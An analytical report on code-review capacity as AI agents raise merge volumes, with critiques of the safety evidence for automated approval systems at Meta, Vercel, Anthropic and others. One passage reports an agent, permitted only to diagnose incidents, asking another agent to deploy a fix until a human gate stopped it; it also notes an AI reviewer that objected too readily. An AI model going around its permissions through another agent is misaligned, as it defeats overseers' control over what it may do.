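The backlog looks as healthy in the last column as in January, even though reviewers are reading at two and a half times the recommended speed. Only the load per reviewer reveals this. Few teams record the hours they spend on review, but a high estimate is enough for a rough check. If each reviewer spent at most ten hours a week on review, they must have read at least 750 lines an hour to approve everything.

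A growing queue of pull requests awaiting review is fairly good evidence that reviewers are struggling to keep up, but a short queue is little evidence that they are keeping pace unless the analyst also knows how closely they read the code.

### Meta's growth in lines per developer

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that lines of code per human-landed diff (a change that a person merged) rose by 105.9% in a year. The number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. Together, these increases amount to about 3.1 times as many lines per developer as a year earlier (2.059 × 1.51).

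Multiplying the two figures is valid only if both are averages over the same diffs, which may not be true. The first covers only diffs that people landed, and Meta also has software that reviews and lands low-risk ones. If the software took over many of the small, routine diffs, the ones left for people would be larger on average even if nobody's work had changed. In that case, the true increase would be less than threefold.

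The load on reviewers would have tripled too if the number of reviewers per developer stayed the same. Meta's reviewers don't seem to have fully kept up. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours has fallen, though the paper's text doesn't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. The authors work at Meta and use these figures to argue for its automated reviewer, so they have a reason to emphasise the strain. But shallower review doesn't easily explain the fall, because it would have raised the share reviewed within 24 hours.

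Meta could ask its developers to spend more time on review, but they might not want to. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review. In a 40-hour week, that is under three hours, enough to read about 1,400 lines at the recommended maximum speed.

### Waiting time across hundreds of firms

The broadest evidence on waiting for review comes from Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who used records of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026 (Woodruff, 2026, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*). *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that review time rose by 49% at firms using coding agents, while the volume of code rose by up to 30%. Formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%.

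An earlier version of the paper covered 718 firms. It found that pull requests stayed about the same size and that firms did not complete significantly more of the tasks in their tracking systems, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). In one case, a junior engineer could produce commits quickly, but the only person allowed to approve them had time to review them about once a week.

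These numbers give a rough estimate of how much the review queue grew. In a steady system, the average number of changes under review equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each spends in review. If pull requests stayed the same size while the volume of code rose by 30%, about 30% more of them arrived. If each also took 49% longer to review, the average number under review would have grown by a factor of 1.30 × 1.49, or about 1.9. This assumes "review time" means the time from start to finish, not hours spent reading.

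The extra requests for changes suggest that reviewers at these firms have not simply started approving code without checking it. They may be sending more back because agents' first drafts are worse, a problem that extra reviewers wouldn't fix. Pipeline Mag mentions another explanation, that some firms tightened their approval rules after outages. The data are observational, so they can't show which explanation is right.

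Sources disagree about whether pull requests have grown. Houck's employer, DX, found that the median size had risen by 64%, while size stayed flat in the Harvard data. The samples differ, and the comparisons may too, since a firm's pull requests can grow over the years for reasons other than agents. An analyst who wants to know how much reviewers have to read should measure lines and pull requests separately, because one may not track the other.

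Data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, also show unfinished work piling up. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) used more than 22 million test workflows from August 2026. The number running on side branches on a typical day had risen by 40% since the first quarter, yet most teams weren't delivering faster. Main-branch tests were succeeding more often than before, so broken code is less likely to explain the delay than it was at the start of the year.

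A team can also merge much more without a matching rise in discussion. *AI usage at Trellis* (Trellis, 2026) reports that monthly merged pull requests rose by 55% and human review comments by 19%. Comments per merge therefore fell by 23%. The reviewers may have become less thorough, or the changes may have become simpler. The team is also small enough that the absence of one reviewer who comments often could visibly affect the figure.

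### Thirty thousand merges a day at Anthropic

Anthropic's volume has grown the fastest. In an article on replacing its source control system, Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and "over 30,000 per day" as of September. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September, so the September figure looks more like a record day than a monthly average. Growth from the May average is about twelvefold if measured to the September figure and about sevenfold if measured to the early September level.

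Even five minutes of human reading per change would take an enormous amount of time at these volumes:

| Changes merged per day | When | Hours at five minutes each | People reading for eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Average for May | 208 | 26 |
| 17,000 | Early September | 1,417 | 177 |
| 30,000 | September peak | 2,500 | 313 |

Five minutes is also not long. At 500 lines an hour, it is enough for about 42 lines.

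The number of merges doesn't measure how much code there was to read. Anthropic also changed what it was counting. Its engineers used pull requests until late May, then moved to change requests in Antique, a new in-house review system that had almost entirely replaced pull requests by mid-July. If agents split their work into smaller pieces in the new system, merges would have grown faster than lines of code.

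In its May essay, Anthropic named human review as a new bottleneck. By October, it named source control, builds and automated testing instead. Merges grew sevenfold in between, which seems hard to explain if a person still had to read each change. The likeliest explanation is that people stopped reading most changes one by one, although the merge counts alone can't confirm this.

Some of Anthropic's staff now spend their time supervising the work of AI agents as a whole. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Employees responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring the agents' pipelines. On a source control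 project, engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system for hypothetical problems, which is a design judgement someone can make without reading every line.

Software does much of the detailed checking. Anthropic estimates that its automated Claude reviewer could have stopped about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The estimate comes from running the reviewer on old changes that people had already let through, so it shows that the tool can catch bugs human reviewers miss. It is much weaker evidence that the tool could replace human review, since the tool would have missed the other two-thirds.

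InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code and that, according to the team, nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, presumably with agents doing most of the reviewing. Counting every round would make that review look extraordinarily diligent, so an analyst should count only the rounds in which a person took part.

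### Apache DataFusion's backlog

Anthropic chose to generate its extra code, but open-source maintainers have less control over how much they receive because strangers can send them changes. Apache DataFusion, an open-source database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October, according to *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). Andrew Lamb, who reviews code for the project, wrote on 1 December that the number was still climbing. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October.

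One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents and that their authors barely read them, if they read them at all. Submitting such a change takes far less effort than reviewing it. Lamb used to feel that everyone who took the trouble to contribute was owed a review, and found it demoralising to give that up.

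The project made four changes:

- Contributors without write access can have only three pull requests open for review at a time, not counting drafts.
- The project's AI policy asks agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers close those that lack it.
- Maintainers are quicker to close pull requests from prolific authors who ignore comments or paste in an agent's replies.
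- Automated tests run on the contributor's GitHub allowance instead of the project's. On some days in the autumn, tests had taken more than seven hours to start, and they now start within minutes.

These rules protect reviewers' time, but they also affect what the backlog measures. If maintainers close 100 pull requests unread, the backlog falls by 100 with no extra review. The limit of three can have a similar effect, because contributors may keep other changes as drafts or on their own copies of the project. An analyst should separately count pull requests closed without review and mark the date of each new rule on any chart. The rise to 500 is also a poor measure of how much worthwhile code is in the backlog, since Lamb believes much of the waiting code deserved little attention.

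Lamb now reviews approved pull requests before they merge and asks for changes much more often than before. The first version of one pull request changed more than 1,200 lines. After several revisions, the project merged 191 lines that showed the new behaviour clearly. This kind of review makes pull requests wait longer, so a manager looking only at speed would count it as a failure.

Lamb sees more and more maintainers approving changes, seemingly because an agent already had, and thinks the code is worse for it. Those approvals would shorten the queue and count as human reviews.

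### Merges and incidents at Honeycomb

Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, set out to double its productivity. According to its *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, merges on a peak weekday rose from about 30 in early 2025 to about 74 in April 2026. The company warns that the average across all calendar days is roughly half the peak. Its weekday average was 47.9 in April and 41.9 in June.

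Agents write most of the new code at Honeycomb, but no software approves changes. Since April, some changes have come from a bot that writes code without a person directing each step. People review the bot's work, which accounted for 8.4% of merges in June.

The company also counted incidents, which can show whether more problems are getting past review. It had about 18.5 a quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. Honeycomb concludes that incidents have grown roughly in line with the volume of changes. Whether that holds for the second quarter depends on the baseline for growth in merges, which the company puts at about 2.5 times in one place and roughly twice in another. If the rate of incidents per merge had stayed constant, growth of 2.5 times would mean about 46 incidents, and a doubling would mean about 37. Chance could explain the difference between 53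 and 46, but would less easily explain the difference between 53 and 37.

A constant rate wouldn't prove that review is as good as before. Better tests could have made up for worse review, or the extra changes could have been easier. Even if the rate is constant, the people on call have to deal with nearly three times as many incidents, which Honeycomb acknowledges has strained its teams.

Honeycomb's blog post *How I Came to Embrace the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026) describes a team that faced a stream of AI-generated changes and decided to accept the bottleneck instead of trying to reduce it, so a long review queue on such a team is partly deliberate.

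Few companies have seen growth like Honeycomb's. Honeycomb cites a DX study of roughly 400 companies in which AI use rose by 65% but the number of pull requests rose by only about 8%. Most teams may therefore face a much smaller problem than Meta or Anthropic, unless each change has become much larger.

### What developers report

In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Of those surveyed, 38% said review cycles had slowed since their organisations adopted AI, while 25% said they had sped up. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports these results and notes that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. CodeRabbit benefits when managers believe that people can't keep up, so the 45% figure calls for more caution than the telemetry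 from Meta.

In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. People may also review that code, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags.

That manual review may not be very thorough. 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, says people skim because they can't read everything and still do the rest of their jobs. Gill has a product to sell, but the respondents' answers are consistent with his claim.

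Kerner also cites a BairesDev survey in which 67% of developers said they spend more time reviewing AI-generated code than a year ago. This is weak evidence that reviewers are overloaded, because developers now receive much more AI-generated code. The time they spend reviewing it would have risen even if their total reviewing time had stayed the same.

### Failing to scale or sorting by risk

One reading of this evidence is that human review is failing to scale. Queues are growing at Meta and DataFusion, reviews take longer at the firms in the Harvard data, and the numbers at Anthropic make it very unlikely that a person reads every change. AI reviewers haven't clearly solved the problem. GitHub's Copilot has carried out more than 60 million reviews, according to *Agentic Code Review*, and more than one in five reviews on GitHub now involves an agent. Yet Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up!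 AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The teams with the worst backlogs may have been the most eager to adopt AI review, which could hide some benefit, but the result is a reason not to treat it as a complete remedy.

The other interpretation is that teams are adapting, and that reading every change was never the goal. Developers in Murphy-Hill's study found it most useful to have proper support and resources for review, have authors do more of the checking, and focus reviewers on what matters most. Meta's automated reviewer handles low-risk changes so people can review the rest. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled, and it responded by adapting its testing, monitoring and ability to undo changes, according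 to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Those safeguards can limit the harm from a bad change that nobody caught in review.

An overall review rate can't distinguish the two. Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a week, 20 of them risky, and reviewed all 100. It now merges 300 a week, 60 of them risky, but still has time to review only 100.

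| | Risky changes reviewed | Routine changes reviewed | All changes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team sorts by risk | 60 of 60 | 40 of 240 | 100 of 300 |
| The team takes changes as they come | 20 of 60 | 80 of 240 | 100 of 300 |

Both teams used to review every change and now review a third of them. The first still reviews every risky change, while the second merges 40 risky changes a week without review. To tell the teams apart, an analyst has to classify changes by risk and calculate the review rate and waiting time for each risk group. The classification should depend on what the code does, such as handling payments or controlling access, not on whether someone chose to review it.

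There is some evidence that projects sort changes by risk when deciding what to review. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects left a far larger share of agents' test changes unreviewed than of their bug fixes. But this sorting is reliable only if reviewers know which changes are risky, and in the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 14% said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently.

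How well a team adapts may depend on its existing practices. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found in May 2026 that AI magnifies the problems of organisations with weak review and unclear workflows. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) cites research by Faros AI and New Relic that also links the extra output to new pressure. Honeycomb attributes its lack of spectacular failures to safeguards such as feature flags, which let engineers switch off new code without another release.

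There is strong evidence that human reviewers aren't keeping up with every change at the organisations that use agents most heavily. The evidence on whether sorting changes by risk makes up for this is much weaker, because the answer depends on what happens to the changes that people no longer read. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics.

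## Judging systems that merge without human review by design

Some companies let software approve changes that look safe, without requiring a person to read them. These merges follow the policy, so they shouldn't be counted as neglected reviews. To judge the policy, an analyst needs to know whether it selects safe changes and whether human reviewers would have caught faults that it let through. Companies have published a fair amount of evidence on the first question but very little on the second.

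### How Meta's RADAR approves a change

Meta built RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) because its developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. According to Adams and colleagues, a change goes through the stages below, and one that fails goes to a human reviewer.

1. RADAR sorts changes by author. People's changes take one route and bots' changes another. The bots include deterministic codemods (ordinary programs that make the same mechanical edit in many files), codemods that use a language model, and RACER, Meta's coding agent, which works from prewritten prompts called runbooks.
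2. RADAR checks eligibility. A runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts and few rejections by people, and it has a daily cap of 10 to 2,000 changes. A human author needs a suitable role and a place in an on-call rotation. Open-source code and code subject to US financial-reporting law always go to a person.
3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. The thresholds are percentiles, so P5 admits only the safest 5% of changes and P50 the safest half. The usual threshold is P5 for people's changes, P20 for most AI bots and P50 for runbooks with a strong record.
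4. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A single risk signal, such as a likely bug or a security hole, disqualifies the change.
5. The automated tests must have acceptable results.
6. An approved bot change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can reject it during the wait.

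Deterministic codemods skip the risk score and the AI reviewer because Meta vets the program once instead of checking each edit. RACER has the tightest controls. RADAR blocks a runbook with a history of reverts, even if its edits are identical to those of a runbook that RADAR allows.

Organisations within Meta can change the thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that the risk score filters out few of their changes, leaving the decision mostly to the AI reviewer. The percentiles are therefore the usual settings, and not every change met them.

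### Deferred review and no review

People's changes go through RADAR in two steps. If a change passes the first, Verification, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. The second step, Approval, applies stricter criteria, and a change that meets them needs no human review.

| Change | Before the merge | After the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Bot's change that passes | A wait, during which a person can object | No review due |
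| Person's change that passes Verification only | The author can merge at once | A colleague reviews it |
| Person's change that also passes Approval | The author can merge at once | No review due |

A deferred review can still find a fault, though perhaps after users have run into it. It is easy to put off because nobody is waiting for it. An analyst should count a deferred review only once it has happened, and record the date.

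The waiting period for bots' changes is useful only if someone looks at the changes during that time. Adams and colleagues don't report how often anyone objected. They also don't divide RADAR's merges among the three rows, so it would be wrong to describe all of them as never reviewed by a person.

### What RADAR's results can support

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. Adams and colleagues conclude that this kind of automation can relieve the review bottleneck "without compromising production safety".

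The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause problems. Suppose a company merges 10,000 low-risk and 10,000 high-risk changes a month. People review all of them at first, and then software takes over the low-risk ones.

| | Low-risk changes reverted | High-risk changes reverted |
|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 15 of 10,000 | 90 of 10,000 |
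| Software approves the low-risk changes | 30 of 10,000 | 90 of 10,000 |

After the switch, unreviewed changes are reverted a third as often as reviewed ones, as at Meta. But dropping human review has doubled reverts among low-risk changes.

Selection alone can produce a very large gap in incident rates. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the rest, regardless of who reviewed them. RADAR adds several more filters. The paper acknowledges among its limits that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random, but its conclusion is worded as though that hardly mattered.

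Another problem is that Adams and colleagues divide reverts and incidents by the changes RADAR reviewed, including 203,570 that it didn't merge. If those changes were never merged, and the rates for other changes count only merged ones, RADAR's revert rate per merge would be just over half that of other changes, and its incident rate would be about one thirty-first of theirs. If people later approved and merged many of the 203,570, the published rates would partly reflect human review.

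The totals also combine very different kinds of work. RADAR was reviewing up to 25,000 changes a day, while the RACER agent was merging about 3,000 a week, so it probably accounts for a small part of the total. Many of the other changes may be mechanical edits by ordinary programs. Without separate rates for the AI-written changes, nobody can tell how they fared.

Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand, and an awkwardly worded footnote seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This evidence is more relevant, but the experts were judging with hindsight, and the paper doesn't give the number of incidents. The evidence would be stronger if they had also judged incidents from human-reviewed changes, without knowing which changes humans had reviewed.

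When Meta relaxed a risk threshold from P25 to P50, changes between those percentiles became eligible for automatic approval. Comparing the revert rate of those changes before and after would have been a better test, because it would have held the type of change roughly constant. Adams and colleagues instead report the pooled revert rate. They say that RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but don't give the earlier approval rate.

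The paper also states that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time 77% shorter, or 3.3 times as long, which would make it 70% shorter. The reported 35% cut in the time that changes spend waiting for and undergoing review doesn't have this problem.

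### GreenLight and the AI companies

RADAR doesn't handle open-source code, so it can't approve changes to PyTorch, the public machine-learning library. In a playbook from May, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for an open-source version. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the result, GreenLight, is now in use and lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's own maintainers.

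The May plan limited automatic approval to maintainers who could already approve changes to the files in question, so anyone else's pull request would still need a person's approval. According to the playbook, the aim is to remove friction from easy changes without lowering the standard for merging. But a second person's review is part of that standard, and the AI reviewer replaces it. That leaves only the author's own reading of the code. Under the playbook, people should read every line of AI code they submit in place of their own. The playbook also barred unreviewed AI code from the main repository, though not from separate experimental ones. GitHub can't record whether a maintainer has read an agent's work before GreenLight approves it.

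Anthropic also divides code by risk. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code", and that some entire codebases require human approval. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasoning behind it, and people check a sample weighted towards risky changes. New AI reviewers start in "shadow mode", where they can comment but a person has to approve. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past them.

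The Claude Code team gave a similar account in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). A named owner has to approve any change to a critical part, such as the product's system prompt, while Claude alone reviews many changes to the "outer layers". The team took more than six months to reach that point. It removed human review from files where, according to Cat Wu, Claude was catching "100% of the issues". That percentage can count only the issues that someone found. Once people stop reading those files, they stop finding the misses that would lower it, and the team has to learn about them from incidents. The team adds the pull requests behind incidents to its tests of the reviewer, which should help with similar faults but may not with new kinds.

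After a model upgrade, an agent that was allowed to diagnose incidents but not to deploy fixes messaged another agent on its own initiative and asked it to push one, but a human review gate caught the attempt, Clinton reports. Clinton does not give the share of merges that no person reviewed or the error rate in the sampled approvals, which would be more informative than this example. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this approach. In *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, it recommends the same division of review to customers, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Launches Claude Ship for GitHub Pull Request Review and Fixes*, reports that the company now offers agents that review, fix and approve pull requests.

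The most permissive of these accounts is *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), which describes a single internal product at OpenAI. A team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, and Codex wrote every line. People could review a pull request but didn't have to, and agents often merged their own. Lopopolo argues that this suits a project where "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but would be irresponsible where agents produce less.

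That policy made review optional for all changes, whereas RADAR selects low-risk ones. Under it, the team also spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI code, which a revert rate wouldn't measure, until it gave most of that work to agents too. The product had hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, so its faults could do less harm than faults in ChatGPT. Citing the experiment as OpenAI's general policy would be a mistake.

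### Comparing changes of similar risk

A fairer test compares reviewed and unreviewed changes within the low-risk group. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* makes this comparison for the web company's own code. An AI model labels each pull request as high or low risk, and Vercel's agent approves the low-risk ones. People must still approve changes to areas such as payments and security, and any pull request that changes 100 or more files.

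| Low-risk pull requests | Merged | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | 671 | 0 |
| Human review | 513 | 2 |

Vercel's conclusion that skipping review made "no measurable difference" is literally true, but two reverts are too few to measure a difference. If the reverts were randomly distributed among the 1,184 pull requests, there would be a 19% chance of both being in the reviewed group.

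The reviewed and unreviewed groups may also differ, because review of low-risk changes was voluntary. Engineers may have asked for it when they were less sure of their work, which would make the reviewed group riskier. And 70% of the voluntary reviews had no comments, so the comparison may be largely between no review and very light review. Vercel argues, in part, that its old reviews were just as light. More than half of approvals came without a comment, and 18% of pull requests were approved in under five minutes.

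Vercel's other results give some support to the idea that sorting by risk lets people focus on high-risk changes. The wait for a first review of large high-risk pull requests fell from 24.7 to 9.0 hours, and reviewers raised a security concern in 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. But they rubber-stamped high-risk changes almost as often as before (11.9%, down from 12.4%). In the only rollback linked to an incident, the classifier had labelled the change high-risk and a person had approved it.

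The classifier labels 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could merge without review unless a separate rule protects the files. Evaluators should ask for this miss rate before looking at reverts, because one security hole can do more harm than a hundred reverted style changes.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports a more striking gap, but it is between AI and human authors, not AI and human reviewers. Intercom, a customer-service software company, merges 19% of its pull requests on an AI's approval alone. On its backend, people reverted 0.53% of AI-authored changes and 5.39% of human-authored ones. Intercom presents this as evidence for its approval system, but agents are involved in more than 93% of its pull requests, so humans must have reviewed most of those. The few changes that people still write themselves may also be unusually difficult, and the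 approval agent does not approve large changes.

### Revert rates by author

Greptile publishes the largest set of revert rates, which covers pull requests merged in April 2026. The intervals below are calculated from its rates and sample sizes, assuming that reverts are independent.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverts per 1,000 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 25,948 | 1.19 | 0.8–1.7 |
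| Claude | 198,969 | 1.80 | 1.6–2.0 |
| People | 674,880 | 2.72 | 2.6–2.8 |
| Cursor's background agent | 7,335 | 3.41 | 2.2–5.0 |
| Devin | 11,131 | 3.50 | 2.5–4.8 |

Codex and Claude have clearly lower revert rates than people. Devin's rate looks higher, but it is based on about 39 reverts, so the difference could be due to chance. These rates don't show the effect of human review, because the table groups changes by author, not by reviewer.

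Greptile's commercial interests could bias it toward presenting agents' code as either risky or safe. The company sells AI review, which is worth more if agents' code needs checking. It also sells an auto-approval feature, which customers are more likely to turn on if they think the code is safe. That feature is still in beta and recommended only for low-risk changes.

Greptile compared AI-assisted changes with changes the same developers made on their own. The AI-assisted changes were reverted 28% less often when they touched ten or more files, but 12% more often when they touched only one. This complicates the comparison because automatic approval favours small changes, where the agents' advantage seems to disappear. Greptile gives no counts for each size, so the 12% difference may be due to chance.

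Projects also differ in what they revert. The revert rate for human-written changes is 2.72 per 1,000 in Greptile's data and about 54 per 1,000 for backend changes at Intercom, while Vercel's baseline is 17 per 1,000. Code quality is unlikely to vary twentyfold between companies like these. They probably count reverts differently, or some teams revert a faulty change where others patch it. Revert rates are therefore useful only for comparing groups within one organisation that defines reverts the same way for both.

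Some faults never lead to a revert because nobody finds them. Suppose unreviewed and reviewed changes each contain ten serious faults per 1,000. If people find four of the ten in the unreviewed code, which nobody has read, and eight of the ten in the reviewed code, which a colleague knows well, the unreviewed code will appear twice as safe. Agents also make it easy to patch a fault without reverting anything. Greptile tracks how often someone edits a file again within a week of a merge. The rate was 5.7% for Codex, 10.0% for people and 13.5% for Devin. It includes quick patches, but also ordinary continuing work.

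Academic research on what happens to agents' code after it merges has the same gap. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents' merged changes were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs. This is better evidence than a revert rate, since developers often fix a bug without undoing the change that caused it. But it compares agents with people, so it doesn't show whether review made a difference. To learn that, a researcher would have to trace later bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the faulty lines, then compare reviewed and unreviewed changes of similar size and risk in the same projects. Each change should have the same follow-up period, such as 90 days, or newer changes will look safer because there has been less time to find their bugs.

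### What an AI reviewer would miss

Anthropic estimated that AI review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The estimate covers only bugs that the old process had let through, so it does not count bugs that human reviewers catch and the AI might miss.

Suppose developers write 90 serious bugs. Human reviewers catch 60 and miss 30, and an AI reviewer would catch 10 of those 30.

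| Who reviews | Bugs that reach production |
|---|---|
| People only | 30 |
| People and the AI | 20 |
| The AI only, if it catches 50 of the 60 that people catch | 30 |
| The AI only, if it catches 40 of the 60 | 40 |

The AI would have to catch at least 83% of the bugs that people catch to match them. Anthropic's estimate doesn't include the share the AI actually catches. A company could measure that share by running the AI reviewer on old changes as they were before anyone corrected them, and checking how many it finds of the serious bugs that people reported.

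How a company tunes its automated reviewer also matters. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI accepted a reviewer that finds somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. That tradeoff is sensible for a tool that advises people, but a system that merges whatever the reviewer doesn't object to should accept more false alarms in order to catch more bugs. A false alarm leads to one human review, while a missed bug goes into the product.

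OpenAI's reviewer also caught a smaller share of the known bugs in code written by Codex than in code written by people. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex changes, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles. The test used GPT-5.1-Codex, which newer models have since overtaken, and the gap may have changed. Trębacz and colleagues warned against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

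### Why a small team can't settle it with reverts

In Greptile's data, changes written by people were reverted at a rate of 2.72 per 1,000 merges. At that rate, a team that merges 300 changes without review should expect 0.8 reverts, so seeing none shows very little.

| Unreviewed merges | Expected reverts | Chance of none | Chance of none if the true rate is twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.8 | 44% | 20% |
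| 500 | 1.4 | 26% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 7% | 0.4% |

In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests at the marketing software company Customer.io. The true rate could still be as high as 6 incidents per 1,000 pull requests. The evidence that merge time fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes is much stronger, because every merge provides a measurement. Teams that try automatic approval will usually need much longer to gather convincing evidence of its safety than of its speed.

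About 1,100 merges without a revert would be enough to conclude that the revert rate is probably below 2.72 per 1,000. A company comparing two groups would need far more, about 8,600 changes in each, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It should let the system select low-risk changes as usual, then randomly choose half of them for human review before the merge. At its peak volume, Meta could collect both groups in little more than a day, though people would have to review thousands of changes they now skip. A company that would accept even a doubling of reverts for the time saved should say so before the test begins.

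A small team can learn more by closely reading a random sample of the changes the software approved. If a reader checks 60 and finds none that should have been stopped, the share of bad approvals is probably below 5%. This limit is loose, but it covers faults that nobody would have noticed otherwise. It depends on the reader being good at finding faults, which the team can test by planting bugs.

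### Counting these merges as a class of their own

Merges made without human review by design should be counted separately from human-reviewed merges and from merges where someone skipped a required review.

| What the policy required and what happened | Merges |
|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change before the merge | 500 |
| Software approved it under the policy, with no human review due | 300 |
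| The policy deferred the review, and a person has since done it | 90 |
| The policy deferred the review, and it is overdue | 30 |
| The policy required a review before the merge, but there is no record of one | 80 |

Half of the changes, 500, merged before any person had reviewed them. The company had decided in advance not to review 300 of these and to review 120 later, so it would be wrong to report all 500 as neglected. The neglected changes are the 30 overdue for review and the 80 with no record, which together make up 16% of the 700 changes that called for human review.

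To put a merge in the second row, an analyst needs a written policy in force on the merge date, evidence that the change met the policy's criteria, and an approval from the software's own account. Intercom labels each AI-approved pull request, which makes the source of the approval easy to check. An approval that an agent submitted under a person's name doesn't qualify, because the record can't show who made the decision. If a person chose to review a change that the policy exempted, as often happened at Vercel, the merge belongs in the first row. Teams that never required review, such as the one Lopopolo describes, need a separate row, because their changes were not judged safe under any rule.

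This class can also hide neglect. A company with a growing backlog could relax its threshold from P25 to P50, and its count of neglected reviews would fall without anyone reading more code. Each report should therefore give the share of merges that the policy exempts, the threshold, the date of any change to it, and the model and instructions the AI reviewer used. In an October post on the PyTorch developers' blog, a developer described having to explain to Claude when a problem should block a merge, because it was objecting too readily. An adjustment like that can change how many pull requests pass even if the written policy stays the same.
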